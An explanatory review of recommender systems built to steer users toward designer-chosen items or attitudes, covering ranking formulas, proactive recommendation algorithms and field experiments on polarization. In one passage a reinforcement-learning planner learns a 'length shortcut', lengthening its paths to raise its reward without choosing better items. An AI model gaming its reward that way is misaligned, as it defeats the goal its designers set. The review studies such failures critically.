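# Recommender systems that steer users toward chosen content, and user autonomy

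## Recommenders, preferences and steering targets

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the films on a streaming service's home page. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. Most recommenders rank items by how likely the user is to engage with them, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Some designers choose content in advance, such as news, a morally demanding film, or political posts that people on both sides value, and build the system to move users toward it. People disagree about whether this improves on what users would get from their own clicks or takes away a decision that should be theirs.

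Paul Resnick and Hal Varian proposed the term "recommender systems" in 1997 for a family of tools that had grown up around Tapestry, a 1992 system from Xerox PARC that let people filter documents by other readers' reactions. Alexandru Mateescu, in 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026), argues that the term framed these systems as advisers and drew attention away from their influence, whereas a name like "preference shapers" would have emphasised it. The term does flatter these systems, but "preference shaper" is also a poor fit for a service that mostly finds people more of what they already like. Which description fits depends on how a given system builds its feed.

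### How a feed is made

Platforms keep most of their code secret, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a common four-stage design from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can move them down. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest this user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. On a service like Netflix, where users don't follow accounts, a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less compute usually picks the candidates. Ranking scores each candidate on the value of showing it to this user now, and sorts by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because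 a ranker that scores items one at a time may fill the top of the feed with ten posts about the same scandal.

When the user scrolls, plays or skips, the system updates its picture of the user and re-ranks what comes next, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025). So each feed partly produces the evidence used to rank the next one.

Most of the interest lies in the ranking stage. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified version of the scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

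```
Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share)
        + 4 × (expected dwell time)
        − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news)
        − 10 × Pr(clickbait)
```

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this item on seeing it, and dwell time is how long the user will look at it. Models trained on past behaviour predict both, largely from how similar users treated similar items. The last three terms estimate what kind of item it is, regardless of how the user would respond. Because of penalties like these, Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

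A designer has to choose the weights, which can't be right or wrong in the same way that predictions can. Suppose two posts differ only in their chances of a like or a comment. The first has a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment. The second, which is provocative, has a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a comment. With the weights above, the first post scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 and the second scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so the second ranks higher. If the designer cuts the weight on comments from 3 to 1, the scores become 0.22 and 0.15, and the first post ranks higher, even though neither the user nor the predictions have changed.

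Platforms make this choice in different ways. YouTube favours watch time, Facebook personalises the weights to each user, and Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm find the weights that best serve an overriding metric such as retention. Even when an algorithm sets the weights, someone still picks the metric. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the result as "the items most advantageous to a platform's goals".

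X, formerly Twitter, made its choices unusually visible on 13 August 2026, when it published the working weights of its main feed, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a close reading of that code, the ranking model predicts about sixty actions for every post. A like carries a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, so a single report does not cancel 468 likes, contrary to a popular misreading. The weights also compensate for rarity, because people report posts so seldom that a small weight would have no noticeable effect. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to how much X's engineers value an action. Other settings show X's preferences more clearly. For original posts between people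 who follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply can rise from 5 to 20, while posts from strangers keep only 75% of their score. Someone at X decided that conversation between acquaintances deserves four times the weight, a judgment that no prediction can settle.

Such decisions change over time. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes a reading of the code released in 2023 in which a reply weighed as much as 27 retweets and a like weighed half as much as a retweet. By that reading, a reply was worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who follows each release, lists five successive weights for the "not interested" button since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. A few designers let users make these decisions instead. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the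 algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky whose ranking users can inspect and change.

### Choosing a destination

A steering target is an item, topic, attitude or habit that a designer chooses in advance and builds the recommender to move users toward. Setting a target requires a view about where users should end up, whereas setting a weight requires only a view about which reactions matter.

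Suppose a video service decides to lead viewers of its cooking videos to documentaries about how slaughterhouses kill farm animals. These viewers came to learn things like how to braise lamb or use a knife. Few have ever looked for such a film, and the service expects most to skip it if it simply appears.

Suppose the formula gives a recipe video a score of 2.9 for a certain viewer and a slaughterhouse documentary 1.2. An ordinary ranker would rank the documentary low. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for any film on a chosen list, the documentary scores 3.2 and goes to the top. This is the crudest form of steering, and it may well fail, since the viewer can still ignore the top item. A more gradual approach is to plan an influence path, a sequence of items that leads in small steps from what the viewer likes now to the film.

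Much of what recommenders do resembles steering but isn't. A service that only tries to predict what its viewers want takes their taste for lamb as given and looks for more lamb. It can fail badly even at this, because behaviour is poor evidence of what people want. Brown imagines stopping at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more like it, or it may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have been hate-watching it, or his spouse may have been talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case.

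A PNAS study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found a gap of this kind in real feeds. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, then compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts they had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that fitted them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage with what angers them and the ranker treats that engagement as a sign of interest. This is a serious failure of prediction, but a ranker that misreads people in this way isn't steering them toward a chosen target. If they stopped replying to infuriating posts, it would stop showing them those posts.

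Recommenders can also change what users want without anyone intending it. Suppose the cooking viewer watches one video about butchering a whole lamb, is shown five more, and after a month has developed a real interest in butchery. The service was optimizing for viewing time, and nobody chose the direction of the shift, though someone may still be to blame for it. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi argue in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that a recommender's constantly revised model of the user helps to construct the user's identity rather than tracking one that already exists. Their conceptual review gives a reason to expect preference shifts, but it doesn't measure whether they occur or how large they are.

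In filtering, the designer removes what seems bad and leaves the rest to prediction. If a service bans clips of people tormenting animals, its viewers can still end up watching anything else. But filtering is sometimes hard to distinguish from steering. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out that it may be impossible to avoid the bad without also defining the good, since a rule against false news doesn't help decide which true news to show. They also ask whether a service that can infer an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold dieting videos from a user who has said she wants them. This works as a filter, but its purpose is close to that of steering, because the designer overrides the user's wishes based on an idea of what would make her better off.

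Deliberate steering is easiest to recognise when users resist it. If the cooking viewers ignore the first documentary, a service optimised only for engagement will stop recommending it. A service with a target will keep recommending it or try another way to persuade them. Outsiders can rarely see the designer's motives, so this persistence is a better practical test.

### What the target may be, and for whom

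Targets differ in how far they reach into a user's life. The cooking example could have any of these:

| Kind of target | In the example | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One particular slaughterhouse film | The viewer watches it |
| Topic | Films about meat production | They take up more of her viewing |
| Attitude | Disapproval of industrial slaughter | Her answers to a survey change |
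| Habit | Checking where her meat comes from | She does so weeks later, in the shop |

The service could use the same films in the same order for all four. A designer who describes the aim as "awareness" may mean the topic or the attitude. A viewer who watches every film and goes on eating lamb with a clear conscience is a success if the target was the topic and a failure if it was the attitude. The service can confirm from its logs that she watched the films, but not what she now thinks or buys.

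Designers also steer on behalf of different parties, sometimes the user. Milano and colleagues discuss a proposal for a "eudaimonic" recommender, from the Greek for flourishing, which would help people find satisfaction through deep engagement with the world. They think it unfeasible, since thousands of years of reflection have not settled what a good human life is. Other designers aim to benefit society, as when a news service tries to widen the political range of what its readers see. Stray and colleagues use this case to show how a value becomes a working design. Some online shops recommend unpopular goods to clear stock, and Milano and colleagues allow that this may be a legitimate interest to trade off against the buyer's. They are warier of states, because a government could use an "ethical filter" to keep politically sensitive material from its citizens. A government could just as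 easily promote material that it favours.

One target can serve several of these parties at once. The slaughterhouse documentaries might benefit viewers who would rather know what they are eating, a public that wants farms to treat animals better, a health ministry that wants people to eat less meat, or a maker of meat substitutes that paid for the campaign. The viewer sees the same thumbnails whichever party the target serves. Animals might also count as stakeholders. Stray and colleagues define stakeholders as those whom design choices affect, including people who never use the service. Taken literally, this definition includes animals, though they presumably had humans in mind.

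### Autonomy

Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own desires and reasons, which takes more than having options. The cooking viewer can scroll past the documentary or close the app, and the service has removed nothing from its catalogue, but she might still object that it has been trying to change her tastes. Brown, writing about the related idea of authenticity, draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that a person's will is her own when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. Frankfurt's account relies on second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose law to please her parents but deep down wants to be a painter. Nobody stops her from painting, but she does not endorse the desire she acts on when she practises law.

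A recommender may make it harder for people to act on their existing desires. Milano and colleagues mention systems that nudge users in some direction, try to "addict" them to a kind of content or narrow the options they see. They place such interventions on a scale from helpful filtering to manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. A recommender may also change the desires themselves. This is harder to assess, because people's desires are always shaped by something. The viewer got her love of lamb from parents, friends and cookbooks, and that doesn't make her disown it.

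Outside influence can help people find out what they want. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. As far as anyone knows, neither company intended this. If one had, the discovery might have been just as true, but she might reasonably have felt differently about it. The same goes for a viewer who can no longer enjoy lamb after the slaughterhouse film. Her new reluctance is still her own even if a service intended it, but that intention gives her a reason to ask how the service went about it.

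## How a recommender leads a user to a chosen item

Proactive recommendation methods lead a user step by step to a target item outside their past interests. Most build an influence path, choosing each item to be close enough to the user's current taste that the user will accept it. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users.

### Learning routes from other people's histories

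*Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first method for leading a user to a chosen item. The motive was commercial, since a business may want customers to come to like a new or promoted product, and simply displaying it amounts to hard-selling.

In one invented example, a viewer named Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the service wants him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. Another viewer, Tom, went from *The Matrix* through *The Abyss* and *The Terminator* to *Avatar*, which James Cameron directed and which has a love story in it. *Titanic* is also a Cameron romance, and a third viewer, Jenny, who likes romances, provides the last link to *The Notebook*. None of the three has watched the whole sequence, but the system can combine parts of it from different viewers.

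The system takes three inputs: the user's history in order, the target item, and a maximum path length, which was 20 in the main experiments. It then runs a loop:

1. Feed the history, the target and the path so far (empty at first) into a model.
2. Use the model's probabilities for every item in the catalogue to pick the next item, and add it to the path.
3. Stop if that item is the target or the path has reached its maximum length. Otherwise return to step 1.

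The model in step 2 is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It predicts the next film in a viewing history much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. For each prediction, the network assigns attention weights to the other items in the sequence, and items with larger weights affect the prediction more. Normally a mask hides all later items. Zhu and colleagues put the target at the end of the sequence and unmasked only that position, so every prediction depends on the target as well as on the earlier items.

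The researchers had no records of anyone being steered, so they trained the network on ordinary user histories. They cut each history into stretches, at most 60 items long for films, and treated the last item of each stretch as the target. The network learned to predict each item from the ones before it and the final one. In effect, it learned what people tended to watch before a given film, although none of them had been steered toward it.

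The same mask contains the "impressionability" factor. The target has a base attention weight, w_t, and the network multiplies it by a number, r_u, that it learns separately for each user:

```
attention weight on the target, for user u = r_u × w_t
```

A high r_u makes the path move quickly toward the target, while a low one keeps it closer to what the user already watches. Zhu and colleagues describe r_u as a measure of how receptive someone is to outside influence. A service that pushes the most persuadable people hardest raises a worry about manipulation.

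r_u probably does not measure a user's openness to influence. Training sets it to the value that best predicts the user's past choices, and nobody in the data was trying to influence those choices. A high value means roughly that knowing where a stretch of viewing ended helped to predict the steps before it. That could be true of a suggestible person or, equally, of someone watching a director's films in order. Zhu and colleagues found that the values followed a bell curve across users and took this as support for their view that people differ in openness to influence, but fitted values can form a bell curve for many other reasons.

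The personal factor also accounts for only a small part of the steering, most of which comes from letting the network use the target at all. On film data, paths reached the target in 0.9% of cases when the network gave it no extra attention, 23.2% when the extra weight was the same for everyone, and 25.9% with the personal factor.

One of the published paths starts from a user whose last film was *Bulletproof*, an action film, and ends at *Mille bolle blu*, a comedy. The first six recommendations are all action films: *The Lost World: Jurassic Park*, *Chain Reaction*, *Anaconda*, *Broken Arrow*, *Fled* and *The Glimmer Man*. Then come *Space Jam*, *First Kid*, *Jack* and *Michael*, and the target is eleventh. Zhu and colleagues call this a smooth transition. Much of it is, but most of the change in genre happens in one step, from *The Glimmer Man* to *Space Jam*. The dataset labels the first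 as action and thriller and the second as adventure, animation, children's, comedy and fantasy, so the two films have no genre in common.

The researchers tested the system with randomly chosen targets on two public datasets. Movielens-1M contains film ratings by 6,040 people, and Lastfm contains the listening records of 896. The system's path reached the target within 20 steps in 25.9% of cases on Movielens-1M and 14.2% on Lastfm. The best conventional recommenders that they adapted for the task reached it in about 7% and 6% of cases, and unadapted ones almost never did.

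"Reached" has a narrow meaning here. The study assumed for simplicity that users accept whatever the system recommends, so these figures count how often the system's own path came to include the target. A system that recommended the target at the first step would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured how natural each path looked, and how much it raised the predicted interest in the target:

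```
interest gain = log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history)
```

P is the estimated probability that the user would accept the target next. The average gain on the film data was 2.61. With natural logarithms, this means the path typically multiplied the probability by about 13.6. A target that was very unlikely at the start would still be unlikely afterwards, since a 1 in 10,000 chance would rise to about 1 in 740.

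### Scoring each step by expected progress

Users skip items, so a path that assumes they won't may stop making sense at the first skip. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* and proposed a method that chooses one item at a time, using the user's latest responses. The method re-ranks an existing recommender's results as a final step, so the service doesn't have to retrain anything.

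Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in space. The dot product of two positions, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, measures how well a user and an item fit. Call the user's position e_u, a candidate item's position e_i and the target's position e_j. Bi and colleagues assume that a user who interacts with an item moves part of the way toward it:

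```
new e_u = γ e_u + (1 − γ) e_i
```

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old position remains. Subtracting the user's old fit with the target from the new fit gives the progress made:

```
(new e_u − e_u) · e_j = (1 − γ) (e_i − e_u) · e_j
```

The factor (1 − γ) is the same for every candidate and can't change their order, so the method drops it. What remains is the guiding score. The method multiplies it by the probability that the user will interact with the item:

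```
score = Pr(interaction) × (e_i − e_u) · e_j
```

This is, up to a constant, the progress that the service can expect from showing the item.

Two coordinates can describe the viewer of cooking videos from the earlier example, the first for her interest in cooking and the second for her interest in what happens to farm animals. She starts at (1, 0), and the target, a slaughterhouse documentary, is at (0, 1). The service has three candidates to recommend. A is a lamb recipe in which the cook briefly mentions the farm, B is a film about a cook who visits a farm and its abattoir, and C is the documentary itself.

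| Candidate | Position | Chance she watches | Guiding score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.355 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The service shows B. She would probably watch A, but it would hardly move her, and she would almost certainly skip C.

If γ is 0.8 and she watches B, her new position is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.94, 0.14). A's guiding score falls from 0.20 to 0.06 because she is now nearly as close to the target as A is, while B's is still 0.57 and C's 0.86. A plain recipe video at (1, 0) now has a guiding score of −0.14, since watching it would move her back toward where she started. Its final score is therefore negative however likely she is to click on it. So once she has moved toward the target, the formula ranks the videos she came for below any that would move her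 even slightly closer.

Bi and colleagues ran this method for 20 rounds of one recommendation each, with 50 randomly chosen targets. They measured interest gain as the rise in the dot product between user and target, so their figures aren't comparable with the logarithmic ones above. The gain was 0.265, against 0.065 for the 2022 method and roughly zero for an ordinary recommender. The hit rate, the share of recommendations that users accepted, fell from 0.556 with the ordinary recommender to 0.402, or from about eleven accepted items out of 20 to eight. Bi and colleagues call the decline acceptable, but a company that depends on viewing time might disagree.

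They also tested a cruder rule that adds a bonus for similarity to the target, much like the bonus of 2 for films on a chosen list. It had a gain of 0.208 and a hit rate of 0.377. The more careful formula did better on both measures, but the cruder rule still moved users nearly four-fifths as far.

### What the simulations take for granted

Neither study shows that this changes people. Zhu and colleagues estimated P in their formula with another recommender, Bert4Rec, which was trained on the same kind of viewing records. It gives *Mille bolle blu* a higher probability after *Jack* and *Michael* because people who watched such films often went on to watch similar ones. Many of those people presumably liked comedies to begin with. We can't tell from the records what would happen if a service recommended the same films to an action fan.

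Bert4Rec was also a weak predictor of real behaviour. Its top 20 guesses included the item a user chose next in only 26.4% of cases for films and 4.9% for music. The researchers counted every numeric rating as positive feedback, so a film that someone gave the lowest mark would count as one they accepted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator may bias the results, and say that a live platform or a human experiment would be better.

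Bi and colleagues tested the method without human data, on 6,034 users and 3,533 items that they generated from random numbers. They also wrote the rules for how these users behave. A simulated user who clicks on an item moves one-fifth of the way toward it, by the same equation that the method uses to calculate guiding scores. The experiment shows that the method would find a good route if people changed in this way, which Bi and colleagues assumed and did not test.

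Some of the rules are more realistic. If at least five of a user's last ten clicks fall in one category, the simulator treats the user as bored and reduces their interest in it. Repeated clicks on the same item also make further clicks on it less likely. But simulated users never come to dislike a subject after watching a film about it, or notice a pattern in the recommendations and resent it. If the cooking viewer clicked on the abattoir film, shut the app in disgust and resolved never to watch anything like it again, the simulator would still move her a fifth of the way toward it.

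The underlying problem is easy to state in the language of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering changing systems. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a user with an equation of this form:

```
user's next state = f(user's present state, what the recommender shows)
```

Steering a user requires some version of f. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from viewing records and Bi and colleagues made theirs up, which was reasonable for a first test of an algorithm. Finding out what f looks like for people requires trials on people.

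### Planning with language models

The 2022 and 2024 methods now serve mostly as baselines for newer ones. Language models were an obvious next step because they already contain much knowledge about films, books and games and can plan a path from one to another. Early versions just prompted a general-purpose model for a path. They could propose sensible sequences but couldn't adapt when a user rejected an item.

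Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable LLM-based Proactive Recommendation Agent*, divide the job between language models with different roles. An Advisor takes the user's history and latest reaction and writes short strategic advice. In one example, the user's preference score rises after the system recommends the game *Call of Juarez*, and the Advisor writes that more open-world action games would help lead the user to the target, *Eidolon*. An Actor then uses this advice to propose the next item. Because a language model may propose an item that isn't in the catalogue, the system replaces each proposal with the closest catalogue item.

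During training, a third model, the Critic, estimates the long-term value of each possible recommendation. The researchers use these estimates to pick the best and worst options at each step, then adjust the Actor and Advisor to produce more outputs like the best and fewer like the worst. The reward behind the estimates measures how coherent consecutive items are, how much closer each item gets to the target, and whether a simulated user accepts it.

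Wang and colleagues tested their method on records of Steam video game players and Amazon book buyers, and report that it raised interest in the target item by an average of 38% more than the best earlier methods. On the book data, the logarithmic interest gain was 1.78, compared with 1.44 for the best prompted planner. On Steam, the improvement came with lower acceptance, at 0.588 compared with 0.651 for the prompted planner. The researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between pleasing users and widening their interests.

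Their users were simulated too. A recommender trained on past behaviour estimated the interest gains, and language models acting as users provided the acceptance and coherence scores. Simulated users can react fluently to a recommendation, but their builders still decide a lot about how they change. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders built from language-model agents, describes a simulator with a setting for how quickly users' memory decays, which makes their interests drift faster or slower. This is useful for testing how a system copes with changing tastes, but not for measuring how fast real users' tastes change.

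### Training a planner by trial and error

Running a language model for every recommendation takes a lot of computation, and a planner that imitates past histories is limited to the kinds of paths people have already taken. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, try to avoid both problems with reinforcement learning. They train a small network on historical sequences, use it to generate many paths to a target, score each path with a simulated user, and adjust the network to make high-scoring paths more likely. The score combines the interest gain, the target's rise in the user's predicted ranking, and the predicted acceptance of the items along the way.

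In the first attempts, within a few hundred updates, the network was producing nearly the same path for every user, always at the maximum length of ten items. Hou and colleagues call this failure the length shortcut. Each extra recommendation raised the reward a little on average, whichever item it was, so the easiest way to increase the reward was to lengthen the path. The network learned to do this before it learned to choose good items, and then stopped improving.

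Their main remedy is to subtract the average reward per step from the reward of every step. If the average is 0.3, a step that earns 0.5 counts as +0.2 and one that earns 0.1 counts as −0.2, so adding an average step to a path gains nothing. They also score each recommendation only by the rewards that come from that point on, compared with those of other paths for the same user at the same position. With both changes, the paths on film data settled at about four items in length.

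In the study's own comparison, the trained network beats every earlier method on three datasets, in both interest gain and acceptance. On Steam, its gain was 1.12, against 0.33 for the system of Wang and colleagues. Using reinforcement learning to train the network for the target raised its gain on Steam from 0.42 to 1.12 but lowered its acceptance rate from 0.745 to 0.563. On the book data, the training raised both.

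Hou and colleagues scored the finished paths twice, once with the simulated user that supplied the training rewards and once with another not used in training. The figures in brackets show how many times more likely the target typically became, again assuming natural logarithms.

| Dataset | Gain by the simulated user from training | Gain by a different simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 2.85 (17 times) | 2.46 (12 times) |
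| Steam | 1.12 (3.1 times) | 0.20 (1.2 times) |
| Amazon-Book | 2.98 (20 times) | 1.77 (5.8 times) |

The new method still came first on all three datasets, and Hou and colleagues conclude that it has learned something general rather than exploiting quirks of one model. That seems fair as a comparison of methods, but the table is a poor guide to how far people would move. For the same paths and players on Steam, the target's estimated chances triple under one model and rise by about a fifth under the other.

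Researchers also disagree about whether the well-known 2022 method moves simulated players toward the target or away from it. Wang and colleagues report that it raised interest in the target on Steam by 0.164, while Hou and colleagues find that it lowered interest by 0.048. Differences in how they prepared the data may explain the conflicting results.

None of this shows that large platforms steer people with such planners. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning recommenders in general as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. A platform could much more easily use something as simple as the 2024 re-ranking formula, although published research would not necessarily reveal that it had.

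### Steering through friends

All the methods so far change the target user's own recommendations. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) proposes to leave those alone and show the target item to the user's neighbours, the people they are connected with, in the hope that interest will spread. The method estimates how the user would respond to the item if particular neighbours had seen it, then searches for a set of neighbours that would improve the user's response without making the neighbours' own recommendations too much worse.

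In the cooking example, the service would recommend the slaughterhouse documentary to the viewer's sister and two of her friends and wait for one of them to bring it up. This steering is much harder for the viewer to detect, because her own feed would show only recipes and the conversation with her sister would be sincere. It also uses the sister as a means of reaching someone else, which is presumably why the method has to track the damage to neighbours' experience.

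### Where the targets come from

A planner needs a target before it can start, but researchers have written little about how to choose one. In March 2026, Xia, Shi and colleagues observed in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* that "most prior work does not clearly specify how guiding targets are chosen". Zhu, Bi and Wang, with their colleagues, all drew targets at random for their experiments. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm without favouring easy cases, but no service would choose targets this way. Hou and colleagues say only that the platform specifies the target, and give the example of a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue.

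Xia and colleagues designed their system to give less popular items a fairer share of attention. A high-level component sets a target every few steps, and a low-level component recommends items that fit the user's current taste and lie near that target. The target is a point in the space of items and needn't correspond to a real item. The high-level component earns rewards for recommending items that users like and for recommending unpopular items, so it learns to set targets near unpopular items that users will like.

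In simulations based on two sets of video-viewing records, this system kept users watching longer than any competing method. On one set, with sessions capped at 30 videos, it earned a total reward of 30.0, against 17.4 for the next best method. But the simulated users quit as soon as they had received three videos in a row from the most popular fifth of the catalogue. Any system that learned to avoid popular videos would keep such users longer, whereas real people often open an app to see what everyone else is watching. Exposure also remained highly concentrated, at 98.2% on a scale where 100% means that one item gets all the exposure, compared with 99.0% for the best alternative.

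Several of the other studies present proactive recommendation as a cure for filter bubbles, the narrowing of interests that can result when a system keeps serving people what they already like. Bi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues make this case in their introductions. But the studies mainly measure movement toward one item. A viewer who went from watching only action films to watching only comedies would score very well, even though her range would be as narrow as before. Researchers who want to broaden people's interests should measure how broad those interests become.

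The same argument about filter bubbles can support steering users toward a very different kind of target. In *ONeRec*, Li, Cui and Hu (2026) also say that ordinary news recommenders make polarization worse. They present a method for guiding readers over many sessions toward an interest in "targeted news", with the stated purpose of "shaping public opinion and contributing to social stability". The formulas would work the same way whether e_j stood for a jazz album, an obscure video or a government's account of a protest.

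## What field experiments found about users' attitudes

Researchers have tested steering on real people mostly in political feeds, and with cruder methods than an influence path. They change the mix of posts people see for days or months, then survey those people. They usually aim to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with this aim, on 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. Polarization fell very slightly, and users had a slightly worse experience on the platforms.

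### Five altered feeds

Participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers. Whenever they opened one of the three platforms, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned a new list for the browser to display. The server also received the control group's posts and returned them unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower feed could not explain a difference between groups. Participants had agreed to let the researchers "make small changes to which content you see on social media" but did not know which of the six groups they were in. This kept their expectations from influencing their answers, but it also made their consent less informed.

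Two of the five rankers only reordered what the platform had already chosen. *Uprank Bridging* scored each post and comment for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and moved high scorers up. "Bridging" content is content that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for bad qualities:

```
score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity
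```

"Persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and stoking outrage, while toxicity covers insults and threats. Suppose one post argues carefully against factory farming but calls people who defend it monsters. It scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity. Another post, a mild story about a family farm, scores 0.4 for bridging and zero for persuasion and toxicity. The first ranker puts the argument on top, 0.6 to 0.4, while the second puts the story on top, 0.4 to 0.1.

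The other three rankers brought in posts that the platform had not selected:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut against expectations, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also used each participant's answers on nine political issues to find posts she would probably disagree with from sources she usually agreed with, or the reverse.
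- *Diverse Approval* replaced all posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics the participant already read about, until they made up at most 15% of the feed. Half the weight went to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

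The designers built the first four to reduce polarization and the last to increase knowledge of the news, though an earlier experiment had suggested that news might reduce polarization too.

### A slightly smaller gap

The researchers measured polarization by asking people to rate each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and to say how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, an index combining the two measures fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group, a very small change compared with how widely people's answers spread around the average. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties' ratings averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5.

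Even these small figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from a fall of about 0.004 to a fall of about 0.05, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The 1.5-degree fall is less certain still. Taken alone, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and its interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. The team had also registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing all ten would make the polarization result non-significant. That correction seems too harsh to me for this outcome, since it was the main target and other experiments found effects in the same direction, but I wouldn't rely on this result alone.

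Participants felt warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own by about the same amount, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. A designer who wants people to hate their opponents less might count only the first change as a success.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much opponents support it. People worry about affective polarization largely because they fear it leads to things like violence, though Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars dispute this link. Their experiment changed affective polarization slightly, but they detected no change in the harms it is feared to cause.

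News knowledge did not improve either, even with *Add News*. The researchers showed participants five recent headlines, some of which they had made false, such as "Harris vows to ban fracking as president", and asked which events had happened. Across all five rankers, scores fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among Republicans and did not change reliably among Democrats. The drop may be due to chance, since the study examined many subgroups and outcomes, but anyone hoping to inform the public this way should check for a similar effect.

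### Differences between the rankers

The pooled result shows whether informed researchers can reduce polarization by changing feeds. It doesn't describe any feed that a platform could adopt, since no participant saw an average of the five rankers. The paper's supplement has the results for each ranker. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level, and a negative experience score means a worse experience.

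| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
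| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular design. But the estimates in this table are too imprecise to rank the designs. Each has a standard error of nearly 0.02, and the team says it lacks the statistical power to tell the rankers apart. *Diverse Approval* comes closest to the original idea of bridging and has the smallest estimated effect, but its developers never systematically checked whether the language model could predict what Republicans and Democrats would value.

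The experience score combines users' answers about whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they thought was bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team adds that it never did a proper round of user testing, so better versions might avoid some of the harm. *Add News* had the largest estimated benefit for polarization but also the largest drop in users' experience scores, and users would have reason to ask why they should accept that drop.

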